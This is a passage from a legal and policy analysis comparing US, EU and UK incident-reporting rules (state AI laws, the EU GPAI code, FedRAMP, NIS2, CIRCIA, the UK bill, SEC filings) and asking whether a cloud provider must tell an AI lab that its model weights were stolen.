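New York's legislature originally chose a broader definition. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a version of the RAISE Act that required developers to report events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and it lists the compromise or release of model weights among the causes. This definition could have covered a theft before anyone was hurt. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers. The amended text uses California's definition almost word for word.

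California's legislature said it requires reports to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A stolen frontier model seems a clear example of an emerging risk, but under the narrower definition an agency could hear about the theft only after the first death, when it would have lost most of its chance to respond. The argument for that definition is that every report tells a state office about a weakness other attackers might still be able to exploit. All three laws partly address this concern by exempting incident reports from public records requests.

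### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers the theft of model weights even when nobody has been injured. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires those developers to report serious incidents, and following the code is one way to show that they comply. The AI Act calls the developer the "provider", a term that doesn't include a cloud company that merely hosts the model.

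A developer that signs the code must report a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days of learning that its model was involved. The term includes the exfiltration of model weights. The code defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor, so access counts even if nothing is transferred.

The wording of the five-day rule leaves some doubt about whether it covers ordinary theft. The rule applies where the "involvement" of the developer's model directly or indirectly "led to" the breach, which fits a model that carries out a cyberattack but is awkward for one that somebody copies from storage. The rule probably does cover ordinary theft, since the mention of an unauthorised actor would otherwise have little purpose. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also treats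 weight exfiltration as a serious incident.

The other doubt comes from the code's glossary, which gives priority to the AI Act's definitions. The act defines a serious incident by its results, and theft of weights isn't one of them. The closest is "serious harm to property or the environment" (quoted in Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). A developer that didn't want to report a theft could argue that copying the weights doesn't harm them. The Commission could answer that losing exclusive control of a model worth billions is serious harm to property, and that the developer had also agreed to a rule that names weights.

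| Law | When stolen weights count | Deadline for the developer | Recipient | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The theft results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The theft results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
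| Illinois SB 315 | The theft results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Unauthorised access or transfer, with no injury needed | Five days from awareness of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

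### The developer can report only what its provider tells it

Under all four regimes, the developer must file the report. A cloud provider that also trains frontier models, as Google does, must file reports about its own models but not about a customer's.

In the earlier example, an intruder enters a provider's systems on 1 March, and the provider establishes on 5 May that the intruder reached one lab's storage. If the provider tells the lab on 8 May and the lab has signed the EU code, the lab has until 13 May to report the theft to the AI Office, so it can meet its deadline 73 days after the break-in. If the provider says nothing, the lab's five days never start, and neither company has broken the code.

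If the intrusion was inside the provider's systems, the signatory may also have to rely on the provider for the content of its report. The first report must cover the dates of the incident, the harm and the chain of events that led to it, "to the best of their knowledge". A signatory that lacks some of this information must say so in the report, then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The AI Office may therefore receive several reports that mostly list information the signatory is still waiting for.

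The American laws require much less: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. New York's act does not stop a large developer from arguing that another party, possibly its cloud provider, was responsible for the harm. The developer would need the provider's records to make that argument, but the act gives it no right to them.

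A provider could choose to report an incident itself. All three states must set up a reporting channel that is also open to the public, and signatories of the EU code commit to telling third parties about direct reporting channels. Neither requires the provider to use these channels, and a report to a state office might not reach the lab.

These laws may still give labs a reason to demand better terms from their hosts. All three states require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft, though the Illinois requirement starts in 2028. A lab could commit in its framework to store weights only with providers that promise prompt notice of any intrusion near the weights. It could then be fined for accepting a hosting contract without that promise.

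## What must providers tell US federal agencies under FedRAMP?

US federal agencies rent from some of the same cloud companies as AI developers but get much firmer promises about breaches. These come from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses cloud services and certifies them for government use. Its rules set deadlines in hours or minutes and list what each report should contain.

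A certificate covers a particular service, and each agency must still decide whether to accept the risk of using it, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. Certificates now have four classes. Class A is for providers in transition to a higher class, while Classes B, C and D replace the old Low, Moderate and High levels, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP (2026) also describes two types of certificate: Rev5, the older type, is based mainly on a provider's documented plans, and 20x, the newer one, is based mainly on measured results. The type determines when a provider must switch to FedRAMP's new reporting rule.

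### The one-hour rule

Under the older rule, set out in FedRAMP's *Incident Communication*, a provider must report any suspected or confirmed incident that causes an actual or potential loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. This includes incidents in which an intruder might have read or altered data, or taken the service offline. The provider must report within one hour of its security or IT staff identifying the incident.

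The provider must send the report to FedRAMP, the agencies' named contacts, and customers that were or may have been affected. For certain types of attack, it must also send the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates cyber defence for civilian agencies. The provider must then give daily updates and a final report covering the root cause, its response and the lessons learned.

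The rule requires reporting about as early as a customer could want, but most providers didn't comply. In April 2026, FedRAMP's *RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* acknowledged that most certified providers "rarely notify FedRAMP of an incident", and attributed this to a rule that was too broad and often unclear. In June 2026, FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* added that most providers were not properly following the procedures.

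The rule covers even a potential loss of availability, so it's hard to believe that most providers had almost nothing to report, though some may have had few incidents and some may have told agencies without telling FedRAMP. The old procedures also didn't require FedRAMP to monitor providers' reporting, according to Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures*.

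### How the 2026 rule works

FedRAMP published the replacement, FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication*, in June 2026. A provider that finds an incident works through these steps:

1. It evaluates whether the incident affects the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, or is likely to. If so, the incident is reportable. The provider has to decide this "promptly", meaning without unnecessary delay.
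2. It rates the likely impact on agencies from 1 to 5. A provider that skips this step has to treat the incident as a 5.
3. It sends an initial report to FedRAMP and the affected agencies.
4. It sends updates until it has resolved the incident.
5. It sends a final report after recovery.

The rating depends on how badly the incident affects customers and how many agencies it reaches. An effect is "debilitating" if it stops most users from using the service or compromises most federal customer data. It is "disruptive" if it compromises large amounts or many types of that data, or blocks many users for less than 24 hours. A disruptive effect scores 3 if it reaches one agency and 4 if it reaches several. A debilitating effect scores 4 for one agency and 5 for more than one, and FedRAMP compares a 5 to a hundred-year flood. Smaller effects score 1 or 2, however many agencies they affect.

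| Class | Initial report, impact 3–5 | Initial report, impact 1–2 | Updates, impact 3–5 | Final report after recovery, impact 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (formerly High) | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| C (formerly Moderate) | 1 hour | 24 hours for a 2, one business day for a 1 | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| B (formerly Low) | 6 hours | One business day | One business day | 3 business days |
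| A (transitional) | 6 hours, recommended only | One business day, recommended only | One business day, recommended only | 3 business days |

Ratings 3, 4 and 5 have the same deadlines within each class, so a provider can get more time only by arguing that the effect was narrow. For stolen data, that means an "extremely limited amount and type".

The initial report should describe the incident and the types of federal data affected, and give a recovery plan. It should also include a timeline of when the incident began, when and how the provider detected it, and when the provider finished evaluating it. After public comments, FedRAMP also asked for a list of the agencies likely to be affected. Updates add the root cause and indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the network addresses an intruder used.

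An agency can search its own logs for those traces, which makes these reports more useful than the notices AWS and Microsoft promise in their standard terms. But the provider only has to send the information it has, and it should withhold details that could help attackers. The rule doesn't list raw logs among the things the provider must hand over.

### Which rule applies in December 2026

Any provider seeking a new 20x certificate has had to follow the new rule since 4 July 2026. This includes Perplexity, an AI search company. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported in November that Perplexity was the first company to get a Class C certificate through the full 20x process. The rule applies to existing 20x services from 1 January 2027, with a grace period that lasts until the first independent assessment started after that date.

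Providers seeking a new Rev5 certificate and those with existing Rev5 services must follow the new rule from 1 January 2027. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Deadlines* allows a provider whose existing service misses that date to file a corrective action plan, but the provider must then comply by 1 June 2027 or lose its certificate. Any provider could adopt the new rule early. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), which runs to 1 December, records no change to the reporting deadlines.

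Rev5 services that haven't switched presumably must still follow the one-hour rule, although FedRAMP now labels the rule's text as legacy material for reference during the transition. In December 2026, an agency that uses two clouds might therefore have one provider that must report within an hour of suspecting an incident and another that must report within 15 minutes of completing its evaluation.

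### The time before the clock starts

The 15-minute limit starts when the provider finishes its evaluation, so it is less strict than it sounds beside the old one-hour limit. The evaluation includes estimating an impact rating if the provider chooses to do so. FedRAMP accepts that the provider may be "hours or even days" into its response by then.

In the earlier example, staff notice odd traffic on 20 March, confirm a break-in on 10 April, and trace the intruder to one customer's storage on 5 May. Suppose that customer is an agency using a Class D service. Under the old rule, the provider has to report within an hour of identifying a suspected incident, so the agency should hear about it on 20 March. Under the new rule, a careful provider would probably decide on 10 April that the break-in was likely to affect agency data. A provider that waited for proof would report on 5 May, 46 days after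 the first suspicion, and could still claim to have met its 15-minute deadline.

FedRAMP also wrote in its June notice that a provider doesn't violate the procedures if it regularly waits for days before evaluating an incident. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that providers "MUST promptly evaluate" incidents. FedRAMP published the notice three weeks before it launched the final rules, and in September it added a definition of "must" as an absolute requirement. An agency could fairly argue that regular waits of several days break the rule, but it would be making that argument to FedRAMP, which has already disagreed in writing.

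FedRAMP instead expects customers to pressure providers. Each report includes a timeline that shows any delay, and FedRAMP thinks agencies would very likely reconsider a provider that kept them waiting. That threat is weaker when an agency has years of email and records on one cloud and can't easily move.

The narrower rule is still defensible. Most providers weren't following the old one properly, so agencies would be better off with a modest rule that providers obey. It's too early to know whether they will, because most of the enforcement starts in 2027.

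FedRAMP must now review providers periodically, and a lack of reports is one of its grounds for doing so. If a provider doesn't know the rules or hasn't put proper procedures in place, FedRAMP will ask for a corrective action plan and allow three months to fix the problem, after which it may revoke the certificate. (The federal board that reviewed the Storm-0558 intrusion also called for special reviews of certified services.)

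A provider that hides its incidents looks the same from outside as one that has none. FedRAMP's April draft partly addressed this by requiring providers to attest in their regular reports that no reportable incident had occurred. Revocation would also hurt the agencies that depend on the service, so FedRAMP might hesitate to use it against one of the largest clouds.

### Why providers no longer report to CISA

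The April draft kept providers' old duty to notify CISA directly. FedRAMP dropped that duty after commenters objected that a provider can't know what an incident means for an agency's work. FedRAMP gives the example of a provider that finds an intruder has copied all the federal data on its platform. The data could be public information that an agency copied from elsewhere, or it could be highly sensitive, and only the agency knows which. FedRAMP therefore expects each agency to assess the damage and report to CISA itself. It also argues that CISA will understand incidents better this way, because CISA doesn't otherwise know which agencies use a particular cloud or what they use it for.

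The drawback is that if one intrusion reaches 20 agencies, CISA may have to piece it together from 20 reports that arrive at different times, and a slow agency could delay a warning to everyone else. Some providers may still have to report directly under older contracts. FedRAMP says these rules have no connection with CIRCIA, a law on incident reports from critical infrastructure companies.

### A stolen signing key

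Suppose 12 agencies use a Class D email service. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the provider's staff discover that an intruder has copied a signing key that could open any of the agencies' mailboxes. They find no sign that anyone has used it, but their logs go back only 30 days.

The provider has to decide whether the theft is likely to affect federal customer data. FedRAMP defines "likely" as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context". A cautious provider would assume that someone who steals such a key means to use it. A less cautious one could treat a stolen key as only a potential loss until there's evidence of use, and conclude that it doesn't have to tell the agencies anything because FedRAMP deliberately removed potential losses from the rule.

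If the provider decides that the theft is likely to affect federal data, the rest of the rule favours the agencies. A provider that doesn't know how bad an effect is must treat it as debilitating until it can prove otherwise. With 12 agencies exposed, the rating is 5. If the provider decides at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, it must send the initial report by 3.15 p.m. and an update every three hours. The report's timeline would show the 54 hours between discovery and decision. Under the older rule, the initial report would have been due by 10 a.m. on Monday.

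The presumption that an unknown effect is serious applies only when the provider rates an incident. FedRAMP could protect agencies better by also applying it when the provider decides whether to report, since the provider is likely to know least then.

### Do a lab's weights count as federal customer data?

A lab's own weights almost never count as federal customer data, which FedRAMP defines as the information that an agency or its authorised users "upload, store, or otherwise supply" to a cloud service. FedRAMP adds in a note that the term refers only to data that agencies own.

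A lab may keep its model weights in a commercial cloud region, a group of data centres open to ordinary customers. FedRAMP may have certified the service there, but the lab isn't an agency and its weights aren't federal customer data. If an intruder copies only the weights, the provider doesn't have to report the theft to anyone under this rule. If the intruder also opens an agency's files, the provider must tell FedRAMP and the agency, but it still doesn't have to tell the lab, because the rule defines affected parties as federal entities.

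The older rule was slightly better for labs that sold their own FedRAMP-authorised AI service, built on another company's authorised cloud. It counted other authorised cloud providers among the customers with a stake in incident reports, so such a lab could have argued that it was owed notice within an hour. Under the new rule, the host can choose whether to give other cloud companies access to reports it posts in an online trust centre, and FedRAMP marked the posting itself as optional on 2 November.

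A lab that sells an AI service to agencies is the provider and must do the reporting. The agencies' prompts and uploaded documents are federal customer data, but the model's weights belong to the lab. The lab needn't tell agencies if someone steals the weights, but an assessor may still check how the lab protects them, because they may fall within the scope of the assessment. Schellman, an assessment firm, describes that scope as whatever is likely to handle federal customer data or could affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability.

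The lab might often have to report a theft from the live service anyway, because an intruder who can copy weights from a machine that is processing an agency's questions may well be able to read those questions too. The lab might also have to report tampering with the weights if the altered model could leak or corrupt an agency's documents. But a theft from separate weight storage might not involve any agency data.

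The definition is less clear when an agency fine-tunes a model, because the service produces the new weights, as it does when a lab trains on Azure. The answer may depend on who owns those weights under the contract. It's also unclear whether the definition covers a model that an agency licenses from a lab and uploads to its own tenant, because the agency supplied the file but doesn't own it. FedRAMP advises providers to ask a lawyer who knows their contracts. Even if the uploaded model counts, the host reports to the agency, and the lab depends on the agency to pass the report on.

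### Contract clauses for government suppliers

A lab that works for the government may also have reporting duties in its contract. Defence contracts use the clause DFARS 252.204-7012, which PolicyRisk's *DoD Demands Cyber Incident Reports* (2026) summarises as covering incidents that affect a contractor's covered systems, covered defence information, or ability to provide operationally critical support. Covered defence information is, roughly, sensitive but unclassified information connected with a defence contract. A general-purpose model probably wouldn't qualify, but one built under a defence contract might.

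A contractor that stores this information with an outside cloud provider must use one that meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, according to Akin Gump's *Proposed Rule on CUI and CUI Incident Reporting Would Create New Requirements*. Contractors that misstate their security can face claims under the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud law. Akin Gump says the Justice Department's cybersecurity settlements under that act have totaled more than $80 million since October 2021.

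The government has also proposed incident-reporting rules for contractors generally. DoD, GSA, and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation*, a 2023 proposal, would carry out part of an executive order on sharing cyber threat information. According to Crowell & Moring's *FAR Council's Cyber Harvest*, it would do this through contract clauses across the federal government. Morgan Lewis' *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army’s Janus Program* (2026) reported that the rule had reached its final stage, with a target publication date of September 2026, though such targets often slip.

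A separate proposal of 23 June 2026 covers controlled unclassified information, which is government information that needs protection but isn't classified. It would give civilian agencies' contractors duties like those defence contractors already have, according to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). An earlier version would have required contractors to report incidents within eight hours of discovery. The revised one allows 72 hours, as the defence clause does, according to Ward & Berry's *The FAR Overhaul’s CUI Rule Heads to Formal Rulemaking*.

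## Do incident reports to regulators reach the provider's customers?

Governments increasingly require companies to report serious cyber incidents to a public authority, even if the intruder did not access personal data. The EU has such rules for cloud and data centre providers, the US has passed a law but not finished its detailed rules, and a UK bill is in its final stages in Parliament. Of the three, the UK bill comes closest to also requiring a provider to tell a lab that an intruder copied its weights without interrupting the service.

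### The EU's NIS2 directive

NIS2, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), sets security and reporting duties for companies in important sectors, including cloud and data centre providers of medium size or larger. A provider that suffers a "significant" incident reports to its national authority or incident response team in stages:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, it sends an early warning, which covers whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.
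2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a first assessment of the severity and impact, with any indicators of compromise it has.
3. Within one month of that second report, it sends a final report on the likely cause and its response. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead, and the final report follows within a month of the provider dealing with the incident.

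The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines when an incident is "significant" for cloud and data centre providers, among others, and some of its tests cover only the provider's own losses. Under Article 3, as reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive*, an incident is significant if it could directly cost the provider more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. The theft of trade secrets also counts, but only if they are the provider's own. The theft of a lab's model weights from its cloud provider could therefore meet neither test, even if the weights were worth billions.

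Article 7 adds tests for cloud providers. An incident is significant if a service is completely down for more than 30 minutes, or if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of data related to the service. The second test has no minimum number of customers or files, so copying one lab's checkpoint would probably be a significant incident. A provider could argue that "data related to the service" means its own operating data, though that would be an odd reading for a storage service. Data centre providers face the same test for data, and must also report if someone compromises physical access to a building.

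### What NIS2 requires a provider to tell customers

Article 23 gives providers two duties towards customers, whom it calls recipients of the service. The first is to notify them "where appropriate", and without undue delay, of significant incidents "likely to adversely affect the provision of those services" (Springlex, *Article 23 Reporting obligations*, 2022). This duty doesn't set a deadline in hours or list what the notice should contain.

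Suppose an intruder copies an AI lab's model checkpoint from a storage service in Frankfurt without slowing the service. The provider would probably have to tell the authorities in Germany or another EU country. It could argue that it needn't tell the lab, because the lab can store and fetch its files as before.

The lab could reasonably reply that keeping files private is part of what a storage service provides. According to The Art of Service's *NIS2 Directive Art.23.1*, the same article describes every significant incident as one with a significant impact on the provision of services, and it counts as significant those that could cause considerable damage to other people or companies. If a theft affects the service for the purpose of telling the authority, it should also affect the service for the purpose of telling the customer. But every significant incident would then meet the condition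 for telling customers, which would make the condition pointless. The provider's reading is probably more natural, and "where appropriate" gives the provider further discretion not to tell customers.

AuditFront's *NIS2 Art.23.2* says the second duty covers customers "potentially affected by a significant cyber threat". Where appropriate, the provider must tell them about the threat and what they can do about it. This duty suits a case such as a stolen signing key that an intruder could still use, but it is poorly suited to a completed theft, because a provider that has removed the intruder can say that no threat remains and that the customer has nothing to do. Neither duty entitles the lab to the dates of the intrusion, a list of files or any logs.

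After consulting the provider, the authority can also inform the public, or make the provider do so, if this would help to deal with the incident or is otherwise in the public interest. But a public announcement would be a poor way to reach one lab, and the authority may not know which lab is at risk.

### National laws and a single reporting point

EU countries had until 17 October 2024 to turn NIS2 into national law, and most missed the deadline. In May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 countries because they had not finished. The number still behind has fallen since then, with Germany's law taking effect in December 2025.

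A cloud provider is generally regulated by the country where it has its main EU establishment, which depends first on where it makes its cybersecurity decisions. For the big American providers, this could well be Ireland or Luxembourg, and both were among the 19. The Commission's thresholds apply directly across the EU, but the duty to report comes from national law. *Incident Reporting*, an overview from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, warns that countries can set their own details. A lab therefore has to check the law of the country where its provider has its main EU establishment, which may not be the country where the lab's weights are stored.

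In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, through which a company could file reports under NIS2, the GDPR and the separate rules for banks. This would save providers some duplicate paperwork, but it wouldn't send any of the reports to customers. Companies would start using it at least 18 months after the change became law, so it couldn't take NIS2 reports before mid-2027. ENISA's existing platform is for another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which makes manufacturers of digital products report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. Those duties began on 11 September 2026, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), and generally don't cover standalone cloud services.

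### CIRCIA in the United States

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them.

These duties don't begin until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and its final contents and effective date were unknown. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

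CISA's 2024 proposal would cover companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, unless they are small businesses. It would also cover some smaller companies, such as certain defence contractors. CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The big cloud providers would be among them, and the largest AI developers probably would be too.

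The theft of a checkpoint could qualify as a substantial loss of confidentiality, so the provider might have to report it. The lab might have to report it too, because the statute mentions unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider. But the lab's 72 hours start only when it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and it may have no reason to believe so until the provider tells it.

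CIRCIA does not require the provider to contact its customers. CISA can share what it learns with network defenders, but it must first remove the reporting company's identity. A lab might therefore read a warning about attacks on cloud storage without learning that its own provider was the victim.

The statute also protects the reports. They are exempt from public records requests, and nobody can sue a company for submitting one. A court can't admit a report as evidence, and an opponent in a lawsuit can't demand it or the drafts the company wrote solely to prepare it. Government agencies generally can't use information they obtained only from a report to take regulatory action against the company. Submitting a report also doesn't waive trade secret protection or legal privilege.

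These protections don't cover records that would exist anyway, so a lab suing its provider could still seek the access logs. The proposed rule might help the lab, because companies would have to keep records related to a reported incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). The provider might then have to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted after 60 days, though the lab would still need to know there was something to ask for.

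### The UK bill

The UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025) acknowledges that providers have no duty under the UK's current rules to tell customers about an incident. They may not have to tell the regulator about a data theft either. In a Commons committee debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the example of an incident that isn't reportable was a ransomware gang taking confidential data without immediately disrupting the service.

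The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would change both rules. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) page, and the Lords then amended it. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons considered those amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Providers don't have to follow the new reporting duties yet, because the duties will take effect only after the bill becomes law and ministers make further regulations.

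Under the bill, a cloud provider would have to report an incident that affects the security of its systems if the likely impact in the UK is significant, even if the service keeps running. It would send a brief notice to the Information Commission, the data regulator, within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. Data centre operators would report to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive the reports at the same time.

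After the full report, the provider would have to take steps to find out which customers the incident had probably harmed, then give them details of the incident and its reasons for thinking they were affected. According to BCLP's *Meeting the cyber security challenge*, the provider considers any impact on a customer's data when judging whether that customer is affected. Stolen weights fit this criterion well. The provider's reasons could be particularly useful because a lab that knows the intruder held a credential that could open its storage can look for that credential in its own logs.

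The customer's right applies only if the incident is significant enough to report. The factors include the number of users affected, the duration, the area, and whether the incident compromised the confidentiality of users' data. Cloud providers must also consider effects on the economy. The theft of one file from one customer scores low on the first three factors, although the file could be worth more than everything else in the building. The government plans to set exact thresholds after consultation, and a threshold based mainly on the number of users could exclude an incident that affects only one lab.

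TLT's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes the duty as owed to UK customers. A US lab that keeps weights in a London data centre under a contract signed by its American parent might therefore not count as one.

The notice to customers could also come late, because the government's summary gives no deadline in hours for it. In the earlier example, the provider confirms a break-in on 10 April and traces the intruder to the lab's storage on 5 May. If it judges the incident significant on 10 April, its full report is due by 13 April, and it then has to look for affected customers, which might lead it to the lab well before 5 May. But if it doesn't judge the incident significant until it finds the intruder in the lab's storage, it has until 8 May to file the full report and can tell the lab after that.

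The Lords also added a clause on AI agents, AI systems that act on their own. In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the radio station LBC, Miller says the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. The clause covers incidents caused by AI, so it doesn't help a lab whose model is stolen.

### Should the reports stay confidential?

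One argument for keeping incident reports confidential is that companies will be more candid. An engineer might write "we think they reached the key store" to an agency that can't use the sentence against the company, but lawyers would probably cut it from a report to customers who might sue. CIRCIA's protections follow this reasoning. NIS2 has a weaker version, under which reporting an incident doesn't in itself increase a company's liability. Companies also worry about how much they must disclose to officials. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that industry's objections to CISA's proposal include the amount of sensitive information it would collect from victims.

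Early findings are also often wrong. A lab that halts a training run and moves its weights because of a false alarm could waste a lot of expensive computing time. A message sent to thousands of customers before the provider has found all the intruder's ways in could also easily reach the intruder, who may be reading some of those customers' email.

The UK government's reason for the new duty is that customers can't protect themselves without the facts. A regulator can't change a lab's passwords or move its checkpoints. The lab may also have evidence that the provider lacks. For example, it might know that an engineer was on a plane when their account copied a file at 3 a.m.

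The candour argument supports keeping reports out of newspapers and courtrooms, but it is a weaker reason not to tell an affected customer in confidence. A provider could notify a lab that rents a whole data centre with one phone call. If the provider fears a lawsuit, legislators could give notices to customers the same protection that CIRCIA gives to reports. An unfinished investigation isn't a strong reason for silence either, since all three regimes already call for reports before the provider knows everything, and a lab's security team can handle a message marked "preliminary" as well as a regulator can.

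The best reason to delay notifying customers is the risk of alerting the intruder, but that risk ends once the intruder is out. A regulator could approve a short delay and set its maximum length, so the provider wouldn't decide alone. The notice could also leave out details that would help attackers, as FedRAMP advises for reports to agencies.

A customer also has to believe the notice when it arrives. Business Quarter cites a survey of 1,000 UK adults in which 46% had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer, which sells email services, ran the survey and asked the general public. But a careful engineer would also distrust an unexpected email about changing passwords. A lab and its provider can avoid this by agreeing in advance on named contacts and a way to verify a warning.

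The table compares the three regimes by the six features of a notice duty.

| Feature | EU: NIS2 | US: CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes notice | Medium and large cloud and data centre providers, among others | Companies in 16 sectors, except most small businesses | Cloud, managed service and data centre providers, among others |
| Who receives it | National authority or response team, and customers in some cases | CISA only | Regulator and National Cyber Security Centre, then affected customers |
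| Trigger | Awareness of a significant incident | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident has occurred, or a ransom payment | Awareness of a reportable incident; for customers, the full report |
| Deadline | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month; for customers, "without undue delay" | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for ransom payments | 24 and 72 hours; for customers, no number of hours in the government's summary |
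| Content for customers | Unspecified for incidents; protective steps for threats | None | Details of the incident and why the customer is probably affected |
| Penalty for silence | Fines with a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the largest providers | A subpoena, then court action | Fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover in the bill as introduced |

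## What do customers learn from securities filings?

A company publicly traded in the US must disclose cyber incidents that matter to its investors. Anyone can read the filing, so an AI lab can learn of a break-in at its cloud provider when investors do. But the provider decides whether to file based on how the incident affects its own shareholders, and a theft that ruins one customer may barely affect them.

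### How Item 1.05 works

Listed companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular financial reports. In 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05 to the form, for "material cybersecurity incidents". Companies' disclosure practices had varied until then, as the SEC (2023) noted in the rule.

A company that discovers an incident must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material. Under a 1976 Supreme Court decision, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. If the company decides the incident is material, it must file within four business days of that decision. The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company. The company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and it doesn't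 have to identify the customers the intruder reached.

The US Attorney General can delay a filing for up to 30 days, and then extend the delay, if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. AT&T used this exception in 2024. It learned on 19 April that someone claimed to have copied its call records, the Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T filed on 12 July, 84 days after it first heard. AT&T wrote that the records came from a "third-party cloud platform" but didn't name it, so another customer of that platform couldn't have learned from the filing alone that it should check its own account.

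Five financial trade associations think the exception is too narrow. In SIFMA's letter *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (10 April 2026), they object that a company has to approach the FBI or another agency with detailed information when it may still be working out what happened.

Companies can use Item 8.01 of the same form to report other events they think investors would want to know about. Reporting under it is optional, with no deadline or required content. In May 2024 a senior SEC official, Erik Gerding, reminded companies that Item 1.05 is only for material incidents. According to SIFMA, companies have since made about 50 cyber-related filings under Item 8.01, while filings under Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025.

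### A disaster for one customer

Suppose an intruder copies the best model of a lab that spends $500 million a year with Microsoft. The lab could lose the asset its whole business depends on. Even if the lab then left, Microsoft would lose less than a quarter of 1% of its sales, based on its revenue of about $212 billion in the year to June 2023. Microsoft might also owe very little in damages if its contract limited its liability as tightly as AWS's standard terms do.

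The SEC expects companies to consider harm to their reputation and customer relationships as well as financial losses, and the theft of a frontier model could make other labs think about leaving the provider. Arguing that a quiet theft does little harm to the provider's reputation would be circular, because the harm is small only while nobody knows about the theft. A provider that owns a stake in the lab would also have to consider its investment. So a provider's lawyers could well decide to file, but it would be a judgement call, and the lab would have no part in it.

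### Microsoft's filing of January 2024

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-sponsored hacking group, in its employees' email. It reported the intrusion a week later in its *Form 8-K* (2024), which consists of a short statement under Item 1.05 and an attached blog post. The statement and the blog post have different legal status.

Microsoft disclosed in the statement that the group had been taking information since late November from "a very small percentage of employee email accounts", including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. Microsoft had removed the group's access by about 13 January. It reported no material impact on its operations and had "not yet determined whether" the incident was reasonably likely to affect its finances. Microsoft therefore used the item for material incidents although it had not determined that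 this one was material. The statement doesn't mention customers.

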